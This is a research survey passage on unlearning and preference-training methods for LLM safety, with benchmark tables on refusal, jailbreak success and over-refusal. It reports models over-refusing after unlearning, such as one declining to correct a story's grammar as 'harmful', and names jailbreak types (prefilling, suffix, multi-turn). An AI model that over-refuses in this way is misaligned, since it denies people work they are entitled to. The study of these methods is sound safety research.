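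"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" shows that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, sometimes shifting probability to answers with the opposite meaning. In its first experiments, models had to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. They were trained on the preferred words with supervised learning, then with DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as a lower-case "yes". Shifts to the opposite meaning tended to occur when the preferred and rejected words were similar in meaning.

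The main experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, the model wrote two replies. A judge model labelled them, and refusals took preference over other replies. When both replies were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. Because both models already refused most harmful requests, over 70% of the prompts ended up with two refusals.

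DPO on these pairs cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drops.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs that the model represents too similarly, and they derive a score for finding them. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and S_l the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

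CHES = S_w · S_l − S_w · S_w

A higher score predicts more displacement. In a test on general preference data, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and the preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which had earlier been suggested as a predictor, did not predict this loss.

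Their remedy, training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the drop returned when they kept more. Adding an ordinary prediction loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Using a different set of pairs, with human labels and replies from a range of models, prevented the drop too.

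Discarding at least 85% of the data is a serious drawback, and the prediction loss may be more practical for anyone with few examples. The experiment also tested safety training rather than unlearning. An unlearning template such as "I don't know" looks very little like the fact it replaces, so DPO may cause less displacement in unlearning. The risk should be greater when the replacement closely resembles the forgotten answer, such as when someone replaces a refusal with a softer one.

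### What each substitute teaches

Yuan and colleagues compared several choices on facts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already knew. They trained it to forget 20 real people, using 20 questions about each, then tested it on 20 other people and on standard benchmarks, including TriviaQA, a set of short general-knowledge questions. For every method in the table, they also trained the model on correct answers about a third group of 20 people.

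| Training on the forgotten questions | Other people | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| "I don't know", supervised | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| "I don't know", DPO | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| "I don't know", supervised, with answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| No replacement (NPO) | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Random text | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

The zeros for other people are a little misleading, because the score is a harmonic mean of several measures and is zero if any one of them is. But the TriviaQA results show claims of ignorance spreading in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' TOFU experiments, models trained with either "I don't know" method also gave that reply to commonsense questions. This barely affects scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

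NPO did even worse on TriviaQA, so training towards a replacement answer is not the only cause of damage there. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs because TriviaQA's short question-and-answer format is too similar to that of the forget set.

The answer-preservation loss applies to retained questions and directly penalises the template answer's probability relative to the correct answer's. Its weight grows if that relative probability starts to rise. Adding this loss recovered much of the lost performance, which supports the idea that an ordinary retain loss fails because it does not directly penalise the template answer.

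The method in the random-text row is the extreme case of an unrelated substitute. It trains the model to give every token in its vocabulary equal probability on the forgotten material. The model learns no stock phrase to carry over to other questions, and here it kept nearly all of its general knowledge. But a model trained all the way to this target would answer questions about the forgotten people with gibberish.

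Training the model towards a plausible false answer keeps its output fluent. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B-chat write five altered versions of each TOFU answer. They then ran DPO with the altered answers as preferred and the true answer as rejected, and added a retain loss. They reasoned that an answer in the model's usual style should require smaller weight changes than a generic template would.

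On the 10% task, a judge model found 86% of replies about forgotten authors sensible and consistent with the question after training on invented answers, compared with 65% after DPO with "I don't know" and 20% after NPO. Training on invented answers kept general utility at the original 0.62, while DPO with "I don't know" lowered it to 0.59. On the 1% task, however, all of the "I don't know" replies passed the judge, compared with 83% of the invented ones.

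Mekala and colleagues also tried training the model on the false answers without making the true ones less likely. The test comparing this model with a retrained one gave a p-value of around 10⁻¹², far below the 0.05 needed to count as forgetting. When the training did both, the p-value was 0.74. Teaching a model a new answer evidently does not remove the old one, which fits what Yuan and colleagues found for "I don't know" training.

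The drawback of this approach is that the model gives misinformation. When trained on one false answer per question, it gave its replies an average probability of 0.87, so it was about as confident as a retrained model. Training on ten lowered the average to 0.65, but five gave the best forgetting score.

Researchers disagree about whether a false answer counts as forgetting. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) calls wrong answers obfuscation and treats refusing to answer as the sign of true unlearning. Its method trains the model to assign equal probability to each option in multiple-choice questions, and the model then declined to answer over 90% of open-ended questions about the target. However, the goal of unlearning is usually defined as matching a model that never saw the data, and such models make up answers. Yuan and colleagues tested a model trained without TOFU's forget set, and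 GPT-4o classified 74% of its answers about the missing authors as hallucinations.

Choosing a replacement answer is harder for models that write out their reasoning first, since the reasoning can contain the forgotten fact even if the answer does not. *R-TOFU* (2025) therefore includes both the usual immediate "I don't know" and a replacement in which the model's reasoning becomes confused and never reaches an answer.

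For safety training, the best replacement answer probably depends on the forget set. Refusals suit harmful requests, because a false answer to a request for bomb-making instructions would still be an attempt to comply. For neutral facts, a template that begins with "Sorry" could increase over-refusal by teaching the model to turn down ordinary questions. None of these comparisons measured refusals of harmful prompts.

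### Safe Unlearning

Two methods built for safety avoid DPO's dependence on the gap by giving the refusal a loss of its own. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Unlearning*, combined three terms:

L = L_g + θ · L_r + α · L_h

L_h lowers the probability of harmful answers with an NPO-style loss. L_r is the ordinary prediction loss on refusals of the same questions. Without it, the model answered harmful questions with strings such as "useruseruser". L_g is the prediction loss on helpful answers to harmless questions, included because the model could otherwise learn to reject everything. The constants θ and α set the balance between the three terms.

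The training set was small. It had 100 harmful questions, each with one refusal and five varied harmful answers from an uncensored model, plus 500 harmless questions. It contained no jailbreak prompts, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. The researchers then put new harmful questions inside 20 such prompts. These are the results for one set of new questions, together with the share of safe XSTest prompts that each model rejected:

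| Training | Vicuna-7B: jailbreaks that worked | Vicuna-7B: safe prompts rejected | Mistral-7B: jailbreaks that worked | Mistral-7B: safe prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 8.0% | 79.8% | 3.6% |
| Refusals only | 68.6% | 30.0% | 38.5% | 26.4% |
| DPO | 11.9% | 37.2% | 14.5% | 13.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4% | 24.0% | 6.9% | 19.6% |

Training for all the models also included the loss on harmless questions. Safe Unlearning reduced Vicuna's jailbreak rate to 7.7% with only 20 harmful training questions.

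Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between refusal training and unlearning to how much questions and answers vary. A jailbreak can reword a question almost without limit, but the harmful answers share steps and phrases, so suppressing a few of them also suppresses others. In preliminary tests, they also found that DPO often made refusals less probable and led the model to answer jailbreaks with nonsense. Their pairs set a refusal against a harmful answer, so this likelihood displacement can occur even when the two texts look different.

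Safe Unlearning also increased over-refusal. It tripled Vicuna's rejections of safe prompts, and on Mistral it caused more of them than DPO did. Although the average jailbreak rate was low, for 45% of the new questions at least one wording still got a reply from Vicuna that the classifier labeled unsafe. The researchers say that many of these replies agreed to help without giving details.

A later version of the paper tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless questions close to the unlearned topics, such as how a city's water supply works, and 97% of the answers were still useful. Unlearning worked less well on requests with no fixed set of steps to suppress, such as a request for a persuasive article denying a historical atrocity. Newer methods have since outperformed this one. *JPU* (2026) uses it as a baseline and reports that nearly all the attacks tested succeeded less often against JPU.

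### DOOR

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, make two criticisms of DPO as a way to teach refusal. One is that the shared weight W shrinks as the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer grows, even if the refusal has become no more likely. With their setting of β = 0.5, W drops from 0.5 to about 0.01 once the ratio between the two answers has shifted by a factor of 10,000, and by then DPO has almost stopped teaching the refusal. A 50-token harmful answer can produce that shift on its own if each of its tokens loses about 17% of its probability.

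The other criticism is that DPO doesn't directly limit responses outside the training pairs. This allows the third-answer problem to recur, because an update can raise the logits of those responses and make the refusal less likely.

Their method, DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal), separates the two jobs. If y_s is the refusal, y_h the harmful answer and r_h the harmful answer's probability relative to the reference model, the loss is

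L_DOOR = average of [ −log π_θ(y_s | x, first k tokens of y_h) + (2/β) · log(1 + r_h^β) ]

The first term is ordinary refusal training, except that the harmful prompt is followed by the opening of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point, and the model is trained to refuse from there. The second term is NPO. The weight on the first term does not depend on how far the probability of the harmful answer has fallen, and that term can improve only if refusals become more likely. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens that a safer model is more likely to produce, such as "cannot". Both versions also train on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's abilities.

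The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. Prefilling attacks start the model's reply with harmful text, suffix attacks add an optimized string of characters to the end of the prompt, and multi-turn attacks work towards the harmful request over several messages.

| Training | Prefilling | Suffix (GCG) | Multi-turn | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
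| Refusals after harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

DOOR resisted prefilling attacks much better than DPO, but refusal training alone accounts for most of that advantage. Adding the NPO term lowered the attack success rate only from 7.1% to 5.5%, though it helped more against suffix attacks. Zhao, Cai and colleagues also measured token probabilities and found that, after a harmful opening, the DPO model assigned refusals a lower probability than the original model did, as their analysis had predicted.

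None of the four trained models resisted multi-turn attacks well, perhaps because the refusal data contained no long conversations. Representation rerouting, which changes the model's internal activations on harmful text, cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks to 21.3%, but prefilling attacks still succeeded 33.8% of the time.

The effect on over-refusal is harder to judge. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest that some of the random openings contained nothing harmful, which would teach the W-DOOR model to break off harmless answers. But the original model's 40.9% refusal rate on XSTest is very high if it covers only safe prompts. Unsafe prompts make up 44% of the full test, so if the rate covers every prompt, a model that made no mistakes would score 44%, and the small differences in that column would be weak evidence about over-refusal.

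## Subtracting a task vector

Task arithmetic takes a roundabout route to unlearning. The developer first trains a copy of the model to produce more of the unwanted text, then moves the original model's weights the opposite way. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ_ft for the copy's weights after ordinary fine-tuning on the forget set, the task vector and the unlearned model are

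τ = θ_ft − θ₀

θ_new = θ₀ − λτ

The scale factor λ sets how far the model moves. At λ = 0 the model doesn't change, and at λ = 1 it moves as far from its starting point as the copy did, but in the opposite direction. The formula doesn't determine the right value, so developers try several and test each resulting model. This takes little compute because changing λ requires no further training.

If the fine-tuning lasted only one step, subtracting the task vector would be gradient ascent (GA). A single step of size η on the prediction loss ℓ gives τ = −η∇ℓ, so subtracting λτ adds λη∇ℓ to the weights, which is a GA step of size λη. Over a longer run, GA recomputes its gradient as the model forgets, and its updates grow. The task vector instead comes from training that makes the forget set more likely, so the updates shrink and the vector usually settles at a finite length.

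That protects against runaway training, but the subtraction is a single step with no feedback. NPO's gradient shrinks once an answer has become unlikely, whereas λτ is the same whether the model forgot the material halfway through the subtraction or never forgot it. The vector also contains every other change from fine-tuning. A copy trained on toxic web comments picks up their length, tone and subject matter along with the toxicity. A safety-trained copy that learns to give harmful answers also learns not to refuse, so subtracting its vector should make refusals more likely.

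### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model has two weights, the first controlling the unwanted behaviour and the second controlling safety. Safety training has left the original model at (0, 0), where the safety loss is at its minimum. Moving a distance y along the second axis raises that loss by y². Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the forget set moves the copy by τ = (0.8, 0.6). This vector has length 1, and its overlap with the safety axis (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.6.

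Subtracting λτ moves the model to (−0.8λ, −0.6λ) and raises the safety loss by 0.36λ². For any vector of length 1 with overlap s, the increase is λ²s², so doubling either the scale or the overlap quadruples the increase.

| Overlap | Task vector | Rise at λ = 0.5 | Rise at λ = 1 | Rise at λ = 2 | Rise per unit of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.28 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
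| 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.16 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 1.78 |

In the last column, λ is set so that the first weight moves back by exactly 1, which keeps the amount of forgetting constant. The values there rise faster than in the other columns because a vector with more overlap also needs a larger λ to produce the same forgetting.

If the developer removes the overlapping part first, the vector becomes (0.8, 0), and subtracting it at λ = 1.25 gives the full unit of forgetting with no rise in the safety loss. Trimming works this well only because the two behaviours are at right angles. If the unwanted behaviour depended on the direction (0.8, 0.6), the original vector would move the model 1 unit along it and the trimmed vector only 0.64. If the behaviour lay entirely along the safety axis, trimming would leave nothing useful to subtract.

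The sign of the overlap matters only if safety training has not reached the minimum of the safety loss. If the loss still rises with slope g along the second axis, subtraction changes it by −0.6gλ + 0.36λ². With g = 1, the loss falls until λ reaches about 0.83 and then rises, and beyond about 1.67 the model is less safe than before the subtraction. A forget set of harmful answers probably fits this case, since learning them raises the safety loss.

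*Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) derives a bound of the same form for a layer of a real network. The average squared change in the layer's outputs on retained data is at most λ² times a weighted sum of the squared length of the vector's component along the retained data's main directions and the squared length of the whole vector. The method shrinks directions that overlap with the retained data but doesn't delete them. A direction with overlap σ keeps a fraction 1/(1 + γ + cσ²) of its size, where the constant c sets the penalty on overlap and γ sets the penalty on total size. With c = 3 and γ = 0, a direction with full overlap (σ = 1) keeps a quarter of its size, and one with no overlap keeps all of it.

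Most of their tests used image classifiers. When they removed groups of five classes from a pretrained network, plain subtraction scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 means matching a retrained model, and the best version of Unmerge scored 0.985. A preliminary test on TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave a forget quality of 0.13 with almost no loss of utility, slightly ahead of the best other method they ran. They did not measure refusals.

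### The 2022 experiments

Ilharco and colleagues wanted to make GPT-2 Large, a model with under a billion parameters, less toxic. They fine-tuned a copy on web comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, subtracted the task vector from the original model, and had each model write 1,000 continuations of "I don't care if this is controversial".

| Model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
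|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Copy trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

The random vector is a useful control because it shows that the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. But perplexity rose only slightly partly because of how Ilharco and colleagues chose the scale. They tried scales from 0 to 1 and reported the largest that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original, so 16.9 is the limit they had set.

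Gradient ascent had no such limit, and running it with the same training settings as ordinary fine-tuning destroyed the model. In a fairer test on image classifiers, the researchers moved the model trained with gradient ascent part of the way back toward the original, which gave a better trade-off than subtraction. Gradient ascent's poor result in the well-known comparison is therefore due more to running it unchecked than to the direction in which it moves the weights.

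They also found that subtraction works less well when a model already shows the behaviour strongly, because fine-tuning then hardly improves the copy at it and the vector gives a less clear direction to reverse. GPT-2 had no safety training, so this experiment could not have shown any loss of refusals.

### Which behaviours can be subtracted

Early tests mostly used tasks whose vectors were nearly at right angles. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied related tasks. They trained image models to tell odd digits from even ones and coloured the digits so that two versions of the task were unrelated, aligned (the same colours went with the same answers) or contradictory. They then added one version's vector and looked for the scale at which subtracting the other's gave the largest gap in accuracy.

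| Relation between the tasks | Best scale for subtraction | Accuracy on task to keep | Accuracy on task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

For the aligned tasks, subtracting nothing worked best. For the contradictory ones, accuracy on the forgotten task fell far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had learned to give the opposite answer. Consistent with this, Li, Zhang and colleagues proved that for a one-layer transformer on simple classification tasks, subtraction can succeed when tasks are unrelated or contradictory, and gets harder as they become more aligned.

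Refusals on different topics look like aligned tasks, so it would probably be hard to subtract refusals on one topic and keep them on another. Harmful answers and refusals look contradictory, so subtracting a harmful-answer vector should push the model towards refusing and would likely cause over-refusal. Neutral facts may be nearly unrelated to refusals, but harmless fine-tuning can also damage safety, so their vectors could still have a safety component. These predictions extrapolate from a digit classifier, which is very different from a chatbot.

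### Ethos

Ethos and SKU are both meant to produce a vector that contains the harmful material and little else. *Ethos* (Gao, Niu and colleagues, 2024) filters the vector after training, on the assumption that fine-tuning barely changes general knowledge the model already has, while unwanted material causes large changes.

They first fine-tune the model on harmless data of the same kind, such as non-toxic comments, which gives an auxiliary vector τ_aux. Singular value decomposition then writes each adapted weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are directions at right angles to one another. If ΔW is the change that toxic fine-tuning makes to the matrix, its components in these directions are

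S = UᵀΔWV

Ethos zeroes every entry of S that is smaller than 3% of the largest entry and rebuilds the vector from the rest. The final model is θ₀ + τ_aux − λτ_filtered.

These are the results for OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, with λ = 0.6:

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.5% | 12.5 |
| Plain subtraction | 1.0% | 16.6 |
| Auxiliary vector added, no filter | 1.0% | 12.7 |
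| Ethos | 0.0% | 12.6 |
| Ethos without the auxiliary vector | 1.5% | 16.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement in perplexity comes from adding the harmless vector, and the filter alone does little. A plausible reason is that both vectors contain the style of web comments, so adding one restores much of what subtracting the other removes. On memorised text, where Gao and colleagues used no auxiliary vector, Ethos did no better than plain subtraction.

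A more basic weakness for safety work is that the filter sorts changes by size and not by meaning. If learning harmful answers causes a large drop in refusals, that drop will pass through the filter with everything else. Gao and colleagues did not measure refusals, but they give one example in which a 7-billion-parameter model, after unlearning, declined to describe a politician in derogatory terms and still answered a neutral question about a journalist.

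### SKU

SKU changes the fine-tuning instead. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, train the copy with three objectives and then subtract the whole vector at λ = 1:

- The first is ordinary training on harmful questions and their answers.
- The second pairs each harmful question with harmful answers to other questions, so that the vector covers harmful writing more broadly.
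- The third pushes the copy's predictions on normal prompts away from the original model's, in the hope that subtraction will reverse the push and preserve normal behaviour.

They tested the method on pretrained models, using GPT-4 to judge whether replies were harmful. For Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Harmful replies | Perplexity on normal prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 19.8 |
| Plain subtraction | 35% | 72.2 |
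| SKU without mismatched answers | 28.5% | 22.9 |
| SKU without the push on normal prompts | 5.5% | 30.5 |
| SKU | 3% | 24.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | over 1,000 |

The mismatched answers account for most of the drop in harmful replies. The third objective improves perplexity, but the reason given for it is doubtful. Divergence from the original model is zero at the original weights and rises in every direction that changes the predictions. To second order, steps of −τ and +τ therefore cause equal divergence, so subtracting the vector does not reverse the divergence. The objective may work through larger, higher-order effects or by changing the rest of the vector.

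Despite the low perplexity, replies to normal prompts became less like the original model's. Their similarity score fell from 0.85 to −1.21, slightly better than the −1.34 for plain subtraction. Liu and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and their models had no refusal training that unlearning could damage.

### Does safety add and subtract?

All of these methods assume that behaviours combine in weight space roughly as vectors do. The argument for this is that small enough weight updates have additive effects, and fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding the vectors of two image tasks kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models.

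Some evidence also comes from behaviours closer to safety. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracting one weight change from the other. If the two changes are c + b and c − b, where c is the shared effect of style and format, subtraction cancels c and leaves 2b. The paper uses such vectors to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and to make models misaligned. *Geometry of Values* (2026) similarly treats an ethical stance as a vector that can be reversed, after separating it from the effects of instruction training.

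Theoretical guarantees that subtraction will spare other tasks are limited. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) shows that subtraction harms another task by at most a constant times C(3/2 + ε), where C is small if fine-tuning changed the model little and ε is the largest cosine between task vectors. The bound is only 40% lower for vectors at right angles (ε = 0) than for aligned vectors (ε = 1). Most of the protection comes from keeping the fine-tuning change small, which also limits how much the model forgets. The survey *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) reports that repeating the subtraction for a series of requests can make the model unstable.

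Subtraction is also difficult because a model learns many things together. Tang and colleagues point out that joint fine-tuning on two datasets "is not additive", so the result may not equal the sum of separate runs. A vector from new training on harmful text may therefore differ from what the original training added to the weights. Subtraction could fail for this reason even if safety has a single direction of its own in weight space.

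Even if the weights added perfectly, refusal rates would not. Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.95 and a harmless one with probability 0.05, and subtracting a vector raises the log-odds of refusal by 3 on both. The probability of refusing the harmful prompt rises only to 0.997, while that of refusing the harmless one rises to about 0.51. Adding the vector instead would cut the probability of refusing the harmful prompt to about 0.49, so the same vector can do serious harm whether it is added or subtracted.

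## The update rules compared on the same models

Most unlearning studies test only a few methods, and each study uses its own models and data, so their results are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues ran seven methods on the same three 7-billion-parameter chat models, with the same harmful answers as the forget set. Their benchmark, MUBENCH, has 18 datasets: four of harmful requests, two of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and twelve that test general ability. They also attacked each model with ten kinds of jailbreak.

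The methods were GA, GA with an extra loss that trains the model to give mismatched answers, NPO, RMU, plain task-vector subtraction, Ethos and SKU. Zhao and colleagues applied all of them with LoRA, training small matrices added to the attention layers and leaving the original weights unchanged.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal activations instead of the probabilities of its answers. If h_θ(x) stands for the activations at an intermediate layer when the model reads text x, u for a fixed random direction and c for a chosen length, the loss is

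L_RMU = average over the forget set of ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α · average over the retain set of ‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

The first term scrambles the activations that the later layers receive on forget-set text. The second keeps the activations on retain-set text close to those of the reference model.

### Results on Llama-2-Chat

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful requests are BeaverTails prompts from outside the forget set, and the jailbreak column is an average over the ten attacks.

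| Method | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks that worked | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Safe OKTest prompts refused | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 53.3% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 4.96 |
| GA | 96.3% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 56.3% | 2.65 |
| GA with mismatched answers | 93.2% | 12.5% | 99.7% | 53.0% | 3.55 |
| NPO | 84.8% | 39.3% | 54.8% | 49.7% | 4.07 |
| Task vector | 89.5% | 25.6% | 46.0% | 43.0% | 4.17 |
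| Ethos | 94.0% | 22.1% | 57.2% | 25.0% | 4.27 |
| RMU | 66.1% | 52.6% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 5.06 |
| SKU | 65.0% | 52.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 5.25 |

Every method that made the model safer also made it refuse far more harmless requests. GA almost eliminated successful jailbreaks, but a model that refused everything would do the same, and the GA model refused nearly everything on XSTest. It refused to correct the grammar in a story about a lost purse on the grounds that the paragraph "contains harmful language and assumptions".

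Plain task-vector subtraction did better than NPO in every column, which is surprising given NPO's reputation as the gentler method. However, NPO refused more of the requests in another collection, DoNotAnswer (97.0% against 90.2%).

RMU and SKU had almost no side effects because they barely changed the model's behavior. After either method, the model refused 67.2% of the forget-set requests, compared with 67.4% before. When asked how terrorists might infiltrate a government agency, the RMU model gave nearly the same list of steps as the original, possibly because RMU normally changes a model's feed-forward layers and here only the attention layers could change. RMU's 8% on XSTest is therefore not evidence that scrambling activations protects a model from over-refusal.

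### The two models without preference training

For Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, the harmful requests in the table come from AdvBench:

| Method | Mistral: harmful refused | Mistral: jailbreaks that worked | Mistral: XSTest refused | Vicuna: harmful refused | Vicuna: jailbreaks that worked | Vicuna: XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 87.0% | 0% | 21.5% | 87.4% | 0% |
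| GA | 11.4% | 81.7% | 1.2% | 32.1% | 80.2% | 0.4% |
| NPO | 98.9% | 75.7% | 11.6% | 76.2% | 85.7% | 8.8% |
| Task vector | 8.1% | 76.8% | 0.4% | 27.1% | 80.8% | 6.8% |
| Ethos | 88.5% | 53.4% | 3.6% | 89.6% | 29.7% | 34.8% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that unlearning harmful answers brings large safety gains only in a model with preference training. That holds for GA, which greatly changed Llama-2 and barely changed the other two models, but not for NPO on plain requests. NPO raised Mistral's refusals from 8.7% to 98.9%, though most jailbreaks still worked. Mistral then refused only 11.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, a much better balance than any method achieved on Llama-2.

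Ethos is a special case because its auxiliary vector came from the retain set, TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA accepts "I have no comment" as an answer, and after Ethos both the Llama-2 and Vicuna models gave exactly that reply to the request about terrorists. Some of their refusals may therefore repeat a phrase learned from the retain set.

The three chat models differ in more than preference training, so Zhao and colleagues also ran GA on two versions of Zephyr-7B built from the same base model, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO. GA cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 74.2% to 60.6% on the DPO version but raised it from 77.0% to 84.9% on the other. This is better evidence that preference training affects GA's results, but it comes from only one pair of models.

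### Where the refusals came from

Refusals rose even though the forget set contained none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that preference training creates a region of the model's activation space associated with refusing, and that unlearning pushes the activations for prompts into that region.

To look for this region, they recorded the top layer's hidden state at the last token of each prompt and plotted the states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the original Llama-2, the AdvBench prompts it refused formed a clearly separate group from those it answered. After GA, both the harmful prompts and the harmless XSTest prompts had moved towards the refused group. After RMU, neither had moved. In Mistral and Vicuna, the refused and answered prompts lay close together, which would explain why GA had no refusal region to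 push them into.

The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because the model computes the first token of its reply from the top layer's state at the end of the prompt. If the reply now begins with a refusal, that state should resemble the states of other refused prompts. The movement therefore mostly confirms that the model refuses more, and it doesn't show which earlier layers caused the change. The explanation also doesn't easily account for NPO's success on Mistral, since Mistral had no distinct region to begin with.

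### A comparison on newer models

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) compared four methods on Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5, up to 32 billion parameters. They used 2,583 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless answer involving the same concept, such as encryption or social engineering. They first fine-tuned the models on all the answers, then unlearned the harmful ones while continuing to train on the harmless ones. In MUBENCH, by contrast, the models had received no extra training on the harmful answers.

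The methods were GA, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after making the unwanted tokens less likely. GPT-5.4 scored replies to harmful questions for harm and replies to harmless ones for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. Kale and Harris also trained two comparison models from the original Llama, one on the harmless answers alone and one on those answers plus refusals of the harmful questions.

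| Model | Llama 3.1 8B: harm | Llama 3.1 8B: helpfulness | Qwen 2.5 32B: harm | Qwen 2.5 32B: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| GA | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Harmless answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | not run | not run |
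| Harmless answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | not run | not run |

GA again reduced both harm and helpfulness the most, even with the retain loss. RMU, which had no effect in MUBENCH, had the best score of the four methods on both of these models when measured by helpfulness minus harm. On Llama, however, ordinary refusal training scored higher (0.43) than any unlearning method. It had an advantage because it trained on refusals of the same harmful requests that the test questions were built around.

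Where unlearning worked depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. On Llama, all four methods did best on encryption, social engineering and telecommunications, and automation was among the worst three concepts for all of them. But on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, automation was among the best three for three of the methods.

The scores need careful interpretation. The original Llama, an ordinary working assistant, scored only 0.26 for helpfulness, so the test seems to favour answers that resemble the fine-tuning data. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a model could learn to separate them partly by style. A low helpfulness score could mean either that the model refuses too often or that it produces broken text.

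### Forget sets of refusals and neutral facts

Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Is Not an Option* that when the forget set consisted of refusals, four common unlearning methods made a Llama model, on average, far more likely to give harmful replies.

Researchers most often study the unlearning of neutral facts, but they rarely measure refusals afterwards. *CALIBURN* (2026), for example, compares its method with seven others on hazardous knowledge and on MMLU, neither of which would reveal a loss of refusals. *Unlearners Can Lie* examines honesty after models unlearn hazardous knowledge, but not most other aspects of safety.

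Sweeney did measure refusals. He trained small models in three stages: first on general skills, then on 64 random secrets, each tied to a named project, and finally on refusing requests about those projects. He then tried to remove the secrets without weakening the refusals. The refusal margin m is the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant reply, and he reported the change in it as

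closure = (m after unlearning − m before) / (m of a model never taught the secrets − m before)

A closure of 0 means that unlearning left the margin unchanged, and 1 means that it matches the model that never knew the secrets. A negative value means that refusals became weaker. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the averages over five trials were:

| Method | Closure | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GA | −43.4 | Far weaker |
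| NPO | −1.3 | Somewhat weaker |
| RMU | About 0 | Little change, but the secrets remained |

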